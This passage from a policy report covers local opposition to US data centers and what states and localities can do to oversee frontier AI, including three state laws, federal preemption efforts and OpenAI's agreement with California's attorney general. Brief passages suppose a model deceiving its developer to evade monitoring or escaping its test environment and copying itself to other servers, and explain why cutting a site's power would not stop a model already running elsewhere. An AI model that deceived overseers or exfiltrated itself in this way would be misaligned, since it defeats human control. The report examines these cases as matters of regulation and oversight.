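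The records of opposition may be too poor to support either explanation. Miklian had language models check 100 entries in a tracker of opposition groups against excerpts from the entries' sources. The models found full support for the named group in only seven entries and partial support in ten. Where no opposition is on record, the reason may often be that nobody recorded it, especially in counties with few reporters.

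### What early news coverage changed

Secrecy should matter less where journalists learn of a project early. Miklian examined 191 counties whose first project appeared between January 2025 and August 2026. By the month a project first entered the records, local or regional journalists had reported on it in 60 percent of the counties with at least three news outlets and 40 percent of the others. In 15 counties the reports gave the date of a coming hearing or vote, typically 12 days ahead, and residents took part in 11 of the 15.

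Public participation was more common in counties with early coverage. By the announcement month, residents had taken some recorded action in 22 of 95 counties with coverage and 9 of 96 without it. Over the next five months, however, local governments adopted restrictions at almost the same rate in both groups, in 11 of 82 counties with coverage and 10 of 82 without. These figures support the claim that access to local media helps people find out and take part, but not Miklian's claim that it triggers more successful resistance.

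Secrecy thus seems to keep residents from being heard more reliably than it gets projects approved. This conclusion is tentative because the samples are small and protests attract reporters, so the opposition may have caused some of the coverage. News coverage is also a limited substitute for disclosure, since reporters may not know an unnamed project's water use or tax terms.

Secrecy can also count against a developer. In the town of Cassville, Wisconsin, neither residents nor town leaders knew who wanted to build a $1 billion data center nearby, or exactly where. Voters met and banned data centers 44 to 0, according to Wisconsin Watch's *In rural Wisconsin, a town pushes aside a plan* (2026).

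### The November 2026 ballot

On November 3, 2026, voters in 39 places across eight states decided 42 questions about data centers, and by Miklian's count all 42 went against data centers. The restrictive side won 60.1 to 88.3 percent of the vote, with a median of 77.2 percent. Voters approved all 26 binding bans, moratoria and conditions on developers, and rejected all six binding proposals to allow or assist a project. The other ten questions were advisory. In Joliet, Illinois, for example, nearly 80 percent of voters told the city council not to approve AI data centers (Miller, 2026, *Voters overwhelmingly reject data centers in local referenda*), but the council does not have to follow their advice.

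The opposition crossed party lines. Miklian could match 38 of the 39 places to presidential results, and 29 of those 38 had voted Republican in 2024. In Trenton, Ohio, where Donald Trump won 77 percent of the two-party vote, 79.7 percent took the restrictive side. In Granville, Ohio, where Kamala Harris won 64.7 percent, 82.4 percent took the restrictive side.

Other trackers define a data center measure differently. *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (Political Wire, 2026) quotes a CNBC count of 41 measures in ten states. *‘Like being hit between the eyes with a sledgehammer’* (Rogelberg, 2026) cites a consulting firm's count of 45, with one exception in Harwood, North Dakota, a town of about 940 people. Voters there rejected, by 325 to 105, a proposal to require an independent review, a public hearing and written findings for large industrial projects. Miklian presumably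 left out the Harwood measure because it did not single out data centers.

The Harwood result is evidence that a town can decline stricter rules, but it is weak evidence of whether residents had wanted their data center. *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers* (Greenwood, 2026) notes that the measure would not have affected the one Applied Digital was already building. The mayor objected to calling the vote a referendum on data centers. Michael Swartz, who led the campaign for the measure, told Rogelberg that residents had about three weeks' notice before construction began in September 2025, half of what Senator Mathern had reported. The mayor had signed an NDA that July.

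Places that vote on data centers are not typical, because opponents often put the question on the ballot by gathering signatures. National opinion also leans against data centers, though less heavily. In a survey of more than 3,200 adults for the University of Virginia's *Data Center Opinion Project*, 65 percent opposed a data center in their area and fewer than one in five supported one.

State governments have been more cautious than voters about restricting data centers. Maine's legislature passed a statewide moratorium in April 2026, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it ten days later (Stateside, *The Rise of Data Center Moratoria*). In November, voters in eight Maine towns adopted their own bans, including a permanent one in North Berwick (O'Connor 2026, *8 more Maine towns adopt data center bans in lopsided elections*).

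### Officials who lost their seats

On March 30, 2026, the city council of Festus, Missouri, approved a development agreement for a $6 billion data center by 6 votes to 2. Eight days later, voters removed all four council members up for reelection, half the council (Tomich, 2026, *Missouri town fires half its city council over data center deal*). The Blaze reports that three of the four had voted for the agreement, while NPR Illinois (2026) describes all four as supporters. On the day of the Festus election, the mayor of Pacific, Missouri, where residents were fighting another proposed data center, lost to a candidate who campaigned on transparency (St. Louis Public Radio, 2026).

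In Independence, five council members had voted to give the Nebius project a 90 percent tax abatement. KCUR's *After these Independence councilmembers supported an AI data center, voters ousted them* (2026) reports that two of them were on the ballot that April and lost by large margins. In September, 68 percent of voters in John Perkins's district recalled him, making him the third of the five to lose his seat. Common Dreams' *Voters in Missouri City Overwhelmingly Vote to Recall Councilman* reports that Perkins had no regrets about the vote and noted that he still had his job cutting meat at a supermarket. He seems more like an official who believed in the project than one the developer had rewarded.

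Recalls usually fail, and they can target the wrong officials. At least 28 officials in Michigan have faced recall efforts over data center votes, but only one recall reached the November ballot, Bridge Michigan reported. Several failed because of problems with signatures or petition wording. The one official on the ballot, Elaine Ferris of Mason, had supported zoning rules that she says were meant to protect the city before a developer arrived. Opponents thought the rules were too weak. Miklian's figures support preparing early in this way, but a few such recalls could discourage other councils from writing early rules.

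In November, voters in Texas, Ohio, Georgia and Arizona also elected candidates who had promised to pause, limit or put conditions on data centers, Saxena reported.

### What residents object to

Residents and officials differ sharply about data centers. In *Local community opposition to data centers is clear and growing*, Rauh, Reece and Simko (2026) searched transcripts of nearly 150,000 local government meetings and found 1,707 that discussed data centers. When only officials spoke, favorable remarks outnumbered critical ones by nearly 25 percentage points. When members of the public made up more than three quarters of the speakers, critical remarks led by about 60 points. People who attend hearings usually feel strongly, so the gap partly reflects who turns up. But the officials' favorable remarks support Molotch's view that many officials want growth even when no one steers them towards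 it.

Koyama, Chen and Saxena (2026), in *The Infrastructure Divide*, studied 798 Reddit posts and 102,328 comments. They used a language model to classify the posts and found that 31 percent opposed data centers, 12 percent favored them and the rest took no side. Among 243 opposing posts that they sorted by argument, the largest group (42.8 percent) was about water and electricity, and the second largest (34.2 percent) was about secrecy and disputed approvals, including distrust of officials and developers.

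These results do not show that a third of opponents object to secrecy. The second group's leading words include "power", "electricity", "city" and "grid", and none of its top ten refers to secrecy or NDAs. In the post chosen to represent the group, the writer complains that officials in New Brunswick, Canada, were courting a data center while warning of power shortages. Koyama and colleagues also sorted the model's short explanations of the posts instead of the posts themselves. They acknowledge that Reddit users do not represent affected communities, and their data end in January 2026, before most of the restrictions. Their study is reasonable evidence that people are bothered by how officials approve a project as well as by what it consumes, but it cannot measure how many would drop their opposition if the process were open.

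### Attention and timing

Culpepper's account of quiet politics predicts that developers will lose influence once the public notices them, and much of what happened in 2026 fits. Rauh and colleagues found that data centers came up in less than 1 percent of local government meetings in early 2023 and in nearly 10 percent by the spring of 2026. Restrictions multiplied as attention grew. Local opposition led to 20 project cancellations in the first quarter of 2026, twice the previous quarterly record, according to a Heatmap News count cited in Reason's *Expect the Data Center Backlash To Get Worse* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported a larger figure from the research group Data Center Watch, at least 75 projects in the same quarter, but that figure includes delayed projects, which developers may still build.

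The alternative explanation is that attention comes too late, after officials have made the decisions that count. Individual projects fit this one better.

| Place | What officials had approved | What the public did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matthews, North Carolina | Nothing yet | Sent overwhelmingly hostile messages | Developer withdrew |
| Cassville, Wisconsin | Nothing yet | Banned data centers, 44–0 | Plan blocked |
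| Wilmington, Ohio | Four rezonings | Rejected all four in a referendum | Rezonings defeated |
| Festus, Missouri | Development agreement | Replaced four of eight council members | New council inherited the agreement |
| Independence, Missouri | 90 percent tax abatement | Removed three of the five who voted for it | Project exempt from the city's later pause |
| Harwood, North Dakota | Rezoning, with construction under way | Rejected a stricter review process | No effect on the project |

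The data center proposed in Matthews would have funded half the town's budget. The mayor told Fortune (2026) that messages ran "999 to one against" and that anyone who voted for it would have lost office. That threat stopped the proposal because the council had not yet voted. Voters in Festus and Independence removed council members, but only after the councils had voted.

The Festus council approved the project eight days before an election, after months of growing opposition, so public inattention does not explain the vote. Council members who approve a project in those circumstances may believe in it or may want to settle the matter before voters can replace them, and developers benefit either way. Public attention seems to have changed many decisions officials had not yet made, but few they had already put into a contract.

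Residents also need officials with the legal power to act. Researchers at Caltech found that people in Texas and Michigan support a state ban about equally, yet only one Texas county has a ban, compared with 12 in Michigan. Texas counties' weak zoning power probably explains much of the difference. Virginia and Pennsylvania do not allow local moratoria, according to Bommarito. Loudoun County, Virginia, concluded that it could not lawfully pause applications and instead began requiring special approval for data centers.

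Whether residents can challenge a decision by petition also depends on the kind of document officials sign. Wilmington's residents could challenge the four rezonings if they gathered 1,122 valid signatures. Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026* records that opponents in Independence tried the same with the tax ordinance, but a judge ruled that it was not open to a referendum. In April, 66 percent of voters in Port Washington, Wisconsin, chose to require the public's approval before the city creates a tax district worth more than $10 million, so residents can vote on the next such subsidy before officials sign it.

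## What states and localities can do about advanced AI

Residents and councils can sometimes stop a company from building a data center, but that gives them no say over the AI that runs in the ones that open. To oversee more capable AI, officials have to know who is training or running which models, receive reports of incidents and tests, check those reports, and be able to stop something dangerous. States and localities have some power to do each of these.

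| Task | Who has a power that fits | What the power reaches |
|---|---|---|
| Know who trains or runs a model | New York's financial regulator and Illinois's emergency agency, through registration from January 2027; planning offices, through permit applications | Registration covers developers of models; applications cover the building |
| Receive reports | State emergency agencies and attorneys general; local fire departments | Serious AI incidents; fuel, batteries and other hazards on the site |
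| Check reports | Attorneys general, through demands for documents; outside auditors in Illinois from 2028; building and fire inspectors | Company records; the building |
| Stop something | Courts, at an attorney general's request; permit offices and utilities | Unlawful conduct; the building and its power |

### Three state laws on frontier AI

California, New York and Illinois have laws on frontier AI that use nearly the same definitions. A frontier model is a general-purpose model that took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train, including later fine-tuning. Most duties fall on large developers, meaning companies with more than $500 million in revenue the year before. The laws address catastrophic risk, defined as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident. The definition covers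 only harm that a model contributes to by helping someone make a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) came first. It requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. They must also publish a summary of their risk assessments with each new frontier model. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose, they must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of the risks from using their models internally. These confidential summaries are valuable because a company may use a model for months before the public sees it.

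New York's RAISE Act became final in March 2026, according to the legal alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and Illinois followed in July with SB 315. The table draws mainly on a comparison in Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
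| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 for registration, January 2028 for the framework and audit |
| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Deadline for a critical incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if people are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
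| Registration | None | Every two years | Every year |
| Outside audit | None | None | Every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The laws' definition of an incident matters more than their deadlines. Theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or loss of control of a model counts only if it results in death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring also counts, if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Regulators would most want to study near misses, such as a model breaking out of its test environment and copying itself to another company's servers. But if the model did this without deceiving its developer or hurting anyone, the developer might not have to file an incident report with any state.

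All three laws exempt incident reports from public records requests. In California, the attorney general or the emergency office can share them with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). That list does not include counties or cities. New York's office can share reports with "other governmental entities", which could include a county. This secrecy is easier to justify than most of the NDAs that data center developers ask for, because a detailed report might teach someone how to steal a model. Lawmakers in New York and Illinois will receive a yearly summary without company names, starting in 2028 and 2029 respectively.

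Only Illinois requires developers to have an outside auditor check their work. The auditor cannot have a financial interest in the developer, and the developer cannot make payment depend on the result. But the developer can restrict note-taking and require the auditor to keep information confidential, and the state receives a redacted copy of the report. The audit also tests whether the developer has complied with the law, not whether its models are safe, so a developer with an undemanding framework could pass. A pending Massachusetts Senate proposal would go further by requiring large developers to hire independent evaluators to assess their models' catastrophic risks every four months, according to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*.

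New York has done the most to pay for staff. Its new office can write rules and charges large developers for its costs. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* also requires a large developer to file a statement before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state. A privately held company must name everyone who owns 5 percent or more of it in the statement. The planning commission in Rosemount, Minnesota, knew far less about the owner of Meta's campus. Illinois has a similar rule, and an earlier text of its law, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, sets a penalty of $1,000 a day for not filing. Neither state can refuse a statement because a model is dangerous, so these rules create a registration system rather than a licensing system.

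The fines are small for the companies that would pay them. A $1 million penalty is at most 0.2 percent of the yearly revenue of any company that counts as large. None of the three laws lets an official halt a model's training or release.

New York's law applies to models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state. It can therefore cover a company that serves New Yorkers from computers in Louisiana, so a state can regulate a developer without hosting its servers. The laws impose no duties on a company that only owns the data center building, or on one that runs a model someone else trained. They also would not cover a developer that trained an equally capable model with fewer than 10^26 operations.

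Cities and counties can add little to these laws. California overrides any local rule adopted since the start of 2025 that specifically concerns how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. Illinois allows only the state to regulate AI, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains. California's law does not affect ordinary noise and water rules, but a county that based a permit on model test results would probably lose in court.

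### Attorneys general and consumer law

State attorneys general can act even where a state has no law on frontier AI. Every state prohibits deceptive business practices, and attorneys general can usually demand a company's documents before they sue. If a developer publishes a safety framework and ignores it, an attorney general could argue that it deceived its customers. Consumer law also covers smaller companies because it has no threshold of 10^26 operations.

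Consumer law fits products that people buy. A company that uses a model only internally has no customers to deceive about it, and a lawsuit usually comes after the harm. An attorney general's office is unlikely to have many people who can evaluate a model, so it depends on someone inside the company to say where to look. SB 53 helps by forbidding developers to use contracts that stop safety staff from reporting serious dangers to the attorney general or federal authorities. The attorney general brings the cases in all three states with frontier laws, and New York and Illinois expressly give private citizens no right to sue over violations.

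### What inspectors can see

States and localities that host data centers also have powers that come from regulating the buildings. A state environmental agency can inspect the generators and their logs. A building inspector can refuse a certificate of occupancy, without which the company cannot lawfully use the building. A 1986 federal law requires sites that store large amounts of hazardous chemicals to report them to state and local emergency planners, and a big data center usually stores enough diesel to be covered.

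These officials have reasons to enter the site, but they can see only generators, pipes and racks of servers. They can't tell by looking whether the servers are running a shopping assistant or training the most capable model in the world. It would be useful for an emergency plan to name someone at the site with the authority to shut the servers down. The contact person in New York's registration only has to answer inquiries.

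Electricity use shows more than an inspection does. Meta's campus in Rosemount has about 178 megawatts of computing power. Suppose each chip, with its share of the server around it, draws 1.4 kilowatts and does 400 trillion useful operations a second. The campus would hold about 127,000 chips, and the time it needed for 10^26 operations would be

10^26 ÷ (127,000 × 4 × 10^14) ≈ 2 million seconds, or about 23 days

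Newer chips would be faster. A state could use calculations like this to find which buildings are large enough to train a model that its law covers, but it wouldn't know whether anyone was training one there, or how.

### Naming who uses the computers

Local governments can ask who will use a data center when its developer applies for a permit. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, advises them to require the names of the developer, its shell companies, the operator and the financiers, and to reject applications that cannot account for the project's expected use of resources. Tucson requires the documents for a data center project to be public 90 days before any public meeting. Commissioners in Mooresville, North Carolina, refused to support a $30 billion project because they did not know which company was behind it.

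Even a complete list of these companies may leave out the AI developer using the data center, which is the company that matters most for AI oversight. AI Now points out that a data center operator sells computing to many other companies, as Amazon does to the surveillance-technology company Palantir. If a frontier developer rents servers from a cloud company, the permit will name only the cloud company. New York's registration names the developer and its offices in the state but not the data centers it uses. A state could close both gaps by asking developers to list every large site where they train or run frontier models, and by sharing the answers confidentially with the host county.

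Because speculative developers have no end user to name when they apply, a city could require them to name one before it issues the certificate of occupancy. AI Now suggests that cities reserve the right to revoke a permit or certificate if a company breaks the conditions attached to it, but cautions that they may need legal advice before taking away anyone's right to occupy a building. By the time a building is ready to occupy, the owner has spent billions of dollars, and a court would look closely at whether failure to disclose a tenant justified closing the site.

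Tax breaks may give states a stronger way to enforce disclosure than fines. California's largest fine for breaking its frontier AI law is $1 million, while Meta's tax exemption in Louisiana is worth an estimated $3.3 billion, or about $165 million a year over twenty years. If a state required an annual statement of who trains frontier models at a site as a condition of such an exemption, the company would have a strong reason to comply. The condition would bind only companies that want the subsidy, though, and a state that has already signed a contract may be unable to add it.

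### Cutting off the power

Delaware's rule that utilities can cut off very large users first in an emergency looks like the closest thing a state has to a way to shut AI down, but lawmakers debated it with household bills and blackouts in mind. Spotlight Delaware (2026) reported that the data centers proposed at the time could double the state's electricity use, and that an independent analysis found wholesale prices could rise by as much as 80 percent. Republicans and some Democrats in the Senate asked whether the data center bills could wait until the next session. Senator Eric Buckson, a Republican, said that unless the aim was to ban data centers, "we should get the bill right". The Senate passed the bills on party lines.

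A utility can use this power to cut off a data center only when electricity is short, so an official who invoked it because of a dangerous model would be acting outside the law. The cut also might not work, because data centers have generators that operators can start within seconds or minutes and that can typically run for a day or more. Data centers in Delaware will also have to supply their own electricity within ten years of opening, and a utility's cut would have less effect on a campus with its own power plant.

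Companies can also move AI work to another site. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, and a 100-gigabit connection can copy it in under three minutes. A company that is still training a model has several times as much data to copy, but it saves its progress regularly and can resume at another site with enough free chips. Closing a campus the size of Meta's in Louisiana would delay the largest training runs, since few other places could take them, but it would do little to stop a finished model already running in several states.

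Local powers over buildings are best suited to finding out who operates in a data center and to dealing with fires, fuel and noise. Using these powers to control a model would be legally doubtful and easy to evade, and would cut off any hospitals or banks that rent computing in the same building.

### The federal attempt to override state laws

Executive Order 14365, which President Trump signed on December 11, 2025, told the attorney general to create a task force that does nothing except contest states' AI laws. Under the same order, a state can lose some of its federal broadband money if the administration considers its AI laws too burdensome. The following March, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard", and in July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal law would override a state law like Colorado's AI Act where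 the two conflict (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026).

An executive order cannot cancel a state law. The Constitution puts federal law above state law, but that federal law normally has to be a statute or a rule that a statute authorizes. The task force therefore has to persuade a court that a state law conflicts with the Constitution or an existing statute. EPIC, a privacy and civil liberties group, makes this argument against both the order and the proposed FTC statement, and the argument seems right. As of late November 2026, Congress had not passed a statute overriding state AI laws.

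Federal pressure can affect state AI laws even without a court ruling. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sued over Colorado's 2024 AI Act. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that mostly requires notices. EPIC said the new law removed many safety and testing requirements. Colorado had amended the act before, so the lawsuits may not have been the main reason for the replacement.

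Congress could settle the question, and members have drafted several bills to do so. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft that would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In July they introduced the narrower FRONTIER Act, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists no action after its referral to two committees. Senators held separate bipartisan talks on a safety bill, but by September they disagreed about how far it should go (Gold, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, 2026). Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends in early January will have to be reintroduced.

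According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new obligations on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits or incident reports. The summary names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the target. States would keep their general laws, rules for companies and people that use AI, protections for minors and control over their own purchases. In return, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend the training, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, with fines of up to $10 million a day. Federally licensed verifiers would assess whether the largest developers had reduced risk to an acceptable level, which is a harder test than Illinois's audit.

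On October 16, Politico published another draft bill, which Anthropic had been circulating privately in Congress. The draft would override some state laws. To block a model, the government would have to show a court that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping control, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Outside evaluators would register with the Commerce Department instead of needing a license.

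Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argued that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make a dangerous release harder to prevent than it is now. The second criticism also applies in part to the FRONTIER Act, which would make its emergency orders the only way for federal officials to restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. Unlike the draft, though, the FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary act first and defend the order afterwards. Going to court first protects companies from an administration that wants to punish them, but it could delay action by days when a model is already spreading.

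Anthropic's position also seemed to have shifted. In June it had asked Congress not to block state rules without a "rigorous" federal law (Sunil, 2026, *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations*). Anthony Cimino, who leads its federal affairs team, said the draft bill put the company's existing proposals into legislative language for a few congressional offices and left out some things it would like to see in law. Mowshowitz (2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*) replied that a company circulates a bill to show what it is asking for. Anthropic has since said that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that it will rewrite it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). The draft is an open attempt by a company to write the rules that would govern it, but it is not capture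 by Carpenter and Moss's test because no policy has changed.

Congress may now be changing direction. On November 19, Trahan called for "floor preemption", under which a federal law would replace weaker state laws and leave stronger ones in place. Democrats take control of the House in January, so the idea has a better chance there than it did in July.

Someone would still have to decide which law is stronger, because each protects the public better in some cases. The FRONTIER Act's middle tier covers companies with revenue above $50 million that have spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years, while the state laws use only a revenue threshold of $500 million. A startup with $100 million in revenue and $2 billion in AI spending would be a large developer only under the federal bill. A company with $600 million in revenue and $700 million in AI spending would be a large developer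 only under the state laws.

### One national rule or state authority

Obernolte and Trahan argue that AI risks do not stop at state lines, because companies build the most advanced systems in one state and people use them in all fifty. In an article quoted in DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), they wrote that protection should not depend on where someone lives. This is a good argument when it comes to stopping a model. A state that ordered a company to withdraw a model could not protect its own residents from it, since a cyberattack can come from anywhere. The federal government can act nationwide, and it has intelligence agencies and specialists in biological and nuclear weapons that no state can match.

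The sponsors also argue, in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte), that a national standard would prevent a patchwork of state rules. The patchwork for frontier AI is still small. The three laws share their main definitions, and a company that reports incidents within 72 hours meets all three deadlines. New York and Illinois would also accept compliance with equivalent federal reporting rules, although Illinois would require a federal audit as well. The patchwork will become a more serious concern if other states follow Massachusetts's proposal with their own testing schedules.

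The argument for state authority rests mainly on the lack of federal action. When Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, he said many in Washington were unwilling to pass a similar law because they were "captive to special interests" (Dougherty 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). He did not prove this explanation, but SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, while the FRONTIER Act is still in committee. States can also try out rules before the whole country adopts them, as Illinois is doing with audits.

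Overriding the state laws before a federal law takes effect would leave developers with no legal duty to report incidents to anyone in these states. A federal law that imposed the same requirements and added a power to stop a model would be an improvement, even if it replaced the state laws. It would matter a great deal whether state attorneys general could still receive the reports and sue, as the FRONTIER Act would allow for those who opt in. If they could not, and a single federal office decided not to enforce the rules, nobody else could enforce them.

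## How infrastructure deals could affect AI oversight

A state can regulate AI developers without hosting a data center, and hosting one may not give a county any power over the models inside it. Infrastructure deals can therefore affect AI oversight mainly by influencing the officials who make them. A legislature that wants another data center might pass a weaker AI law, or an attorney general might enforce a good law timidly. No published study appears to measure either effect, so the evidence comes from individual cases and from older industries that bargained with state and local governments.

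### Revenue and the next investment

A company can punish a state for passing a law like New York's by building its next campus elsewhere, although moving its servers would not exempt it from the law. The company loses little if it was already choosing between several good sites. Data centers supply 31 percent of one Virginia locality's total revenue, and a legislator from such a place might oppose an AI bill even if no company had contacted them.

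Fracking, which breaks up underground rock to release oil and gas, provides some evidence that money can build local support. New York residents were more likely to win a town ban on fracking where they worried about nearby drilling and few landowners stood to earn money from gas leases, according to a 2016 study by Dokshin that Miklian cites. A data center pays fewer people directly, so its local support may be weaker.

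Virginia has the world's largest data center market, so it is the obvious place to look for the same effect on AI laws. In February 2025 its legislature passed HB 2094, which set requirements for companies that develop or use AI for important decisions about people, such as hiring. Governor Glenn Youngkin vetoed it. The title of a commentary by the law firm Reed Smith, *Veto means no new AI regulation for the data center capital*, links the veto to data centers. *Governor's Veto* (2025), from the Virginia Governor's office, argues that the bill would slow job creation, discourage business investment and limit access to new technology. It mentions startups and small firms but not data centers.

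Business groups had asked for the veto. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) wrote to Youngkin that nobody had properly analyzed the bill's effect on smaller businesses and that lawmakers should rely on existing laws first. Youngkin's veto message also cited existing laws and the burden on small firms. These are standard objections to regulation, and a governor who had campaigned for business growth could easily have raised them without the letter. The veto is good evidence that the prospect of investment can defeat an AI bill, but weak evidence that Youngkin had data centers in mind.

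The Virginia General Assembly's *House Bill No. 1521* (2026) connects data center investment to limits on AI regulation. Its findings describe the state's data centers and call a regulatory environment that "attracts and retains such investment" essential to Virginia's prosperity. Under the bill, any state or local restriction on the lawful private use of computing would have to survive strict scrutiny, the most demanding test American courts apply. An agency that wanted to halt a dangerous training run would have to prove that no milder measure would work. Cities and counties could not add their own AI rules, although they would keep their powers over zoning and noise.

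The header of HB 1521 states that the legislature's drafting office did not prepare the bill. *State Legislatures Attempt to Restrict Local Governments from Regulating AI* (2026), by LSSC, a group that opposes state preemption, lists it among five "right to compute" bills. Most of the five follow a model from the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), a conservative organization that circulates draft laws. HB 1521 was not one of the two AI bills that LSSC described as actively moving in late April. The bill shows that someone made the argument to Virginia's legislature, but not that the legislature accepted it.

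Before Montana enacted its right-to-compute law in 2025, lawmakers dropped a shutdown requirement for AI that controls critical infrastructure and kept only a duty to have a risk management policy, according to MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom*. That is a loss for oversight. But the Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* cites property rights and free expression, and Montana is not a major data center state, so dependence on the industry does not explain this loss.

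### Federal money in Virginia

Several of Virginia's AI bills stalled in 2026 over a threat to federal funding. Under President Trump's December 2025 order, the state could lose more than $800 million in broadband funds if its AI laws were too strict. Cardinal News' *AI bills faced a logjam in the General Assembly* (2026) reports that Delegate Cliff Hayes, who chaired the House technology committee, would not advance a bill that put the money at risk. The committee postponed bills on chatbots that talk to minors and on insurers' use of AI. Senator Saddam Salim, who sponsored the insurance bill, thought his colleagues were using the order as a "smoke screen".

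Governor Abigail Spanberger's spokesperson told WHRO (2026), a public broadcaster, that AI legislation should fit her goal of making Virginia the top state for business and also take account of the federal threat. MLex's *Va. enacts data center bills addressing energy demand, costs, environment* reports that Spanberger approved more than half a dozen bills on those subjects that year. If fear of losing data centers had stopped the AI bills, it should have stopped these first, because they affect the industry's costs directly. The federal threat explains the difference better, since it applied to AI laws and not to electricity rates.

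Virginia legislators postponed AI rules to protect infrastructure money. A company might get the same result if it made its next data center campus depend on an AI bill as openly as Trump made broadband money depend on one.

### OpenAI's promise to stay in California

No company appears to have publicly threatened to cancel a data center over an AI safety bill. The closest case involves OpenAI's headquarters. In 2025 OpenAI wanted to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company legally required to consider its mission as well as profit. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, could object because OpenAI's parent is a nonprofit and his office supervises charities.

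The Decoder's *OpenAI leaders have discussed leaving California, according to the Wall Street Journal* describes a report that executives had talked about leaving if the state obstructed the plan. A spokesperson said the company had no concrete plans to move. According to India West, Bonta's office was preparing a lawsuit. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, says he told Bonta that the company would not threaten to leave if the state sued.

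In October 2025, California Attorney General Rob Bonta agreed not to object to OpenAI's restructuring in return for several commitments. The first in *MOU Between OpenAI and California AG* (2025) is that OpenAI will keep its headquarters in the state, where it is "now able to expand its footprint". Under the safety terms, which come next, a committee of the nonprofit's board can stop the release of a model, and OpenAI must tell the attorney general before materially changing that committee's powers. Senior managers will be available to meet Bonta's office every quarter.

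Investment and AI safety were therefore part of one bargain, but it is hard to argue that OpenAI's promise to stay in California led to weaker oversight. Bonta obtained a commitment about halting models, which none of the state frontier laws contains, although a committee of OpenAI's own board, not the state, has the power to halt them. Moving would not have freed OpenAI from Bonta's supervision, because the law he relied on also covers out-of-state nonprofits that do business or hold assets in California. Critics still found important gaps in the safeguards, according to Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025), and OpenAI did not answer questions about how the nonprofit would stay independent.

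OpenAI had also linked regulation to the economy that August. In a letter on California's approach to AI rules, OpenAI (2025) wrote that the state must remain the "engine of US economic competitiveness" and should ensure that companies follow federal and global safety systems. This appeal from one of the state's best-known companies did not prevent Governor Gavin Newsom from signing SB 53, the first state law on frontier AI, the next month.

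### Whether states with more investment pass weaker laws

The idea that states choose between attracting data centers and regulating AI seems to fit two events from one week of December 2025, but it does not fit a wider comparison. That week, New York's governor signed the RAISE Act, and Louisiana's utility commission adopted its Lightning rule for faster power plant approvals (LexisNexis, 2025).

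The table's sources are Steptoe's *State AI Legislative Tracker* for Texas's AI law, KPBS's *State senator says new data center laws will protect consumers* (2026) for California's data center laws, and a summary by the law firm McGuireWoods (2026) for Illinois's pause.

| State | AI law | Data center policy in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California | Frontier law, 2025 | Two new laws on costs to customers and the environment |
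| New York | Frontier law, final in 2026 | Statewide halt to permits |
| Illinois | Frontier law, 2026 | Pause on new tax incentive agreements |
| Virginia | No frontier law; broader AI bill vetoed in 2025 | More than half a dozen laws on energy, costs and the environment |
| Texas | No frontier law; 2025 law on uses of AI, with civil penalties | Governor called for a halt to grid approvals |
| Louisiana | No frontier law | Written commitments required for the tax exemption |

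California, Illinois, Texas and Virginia all have large data center industries, and two of them have laws regulating frontier AI. Democratic governors signed all three state frontier AI laws, which suggests that the governor's party matters more than the size of a state's data center industry. California also has most of the leading AI developers, so if investment alone made states lenient, it should have been the last to act.

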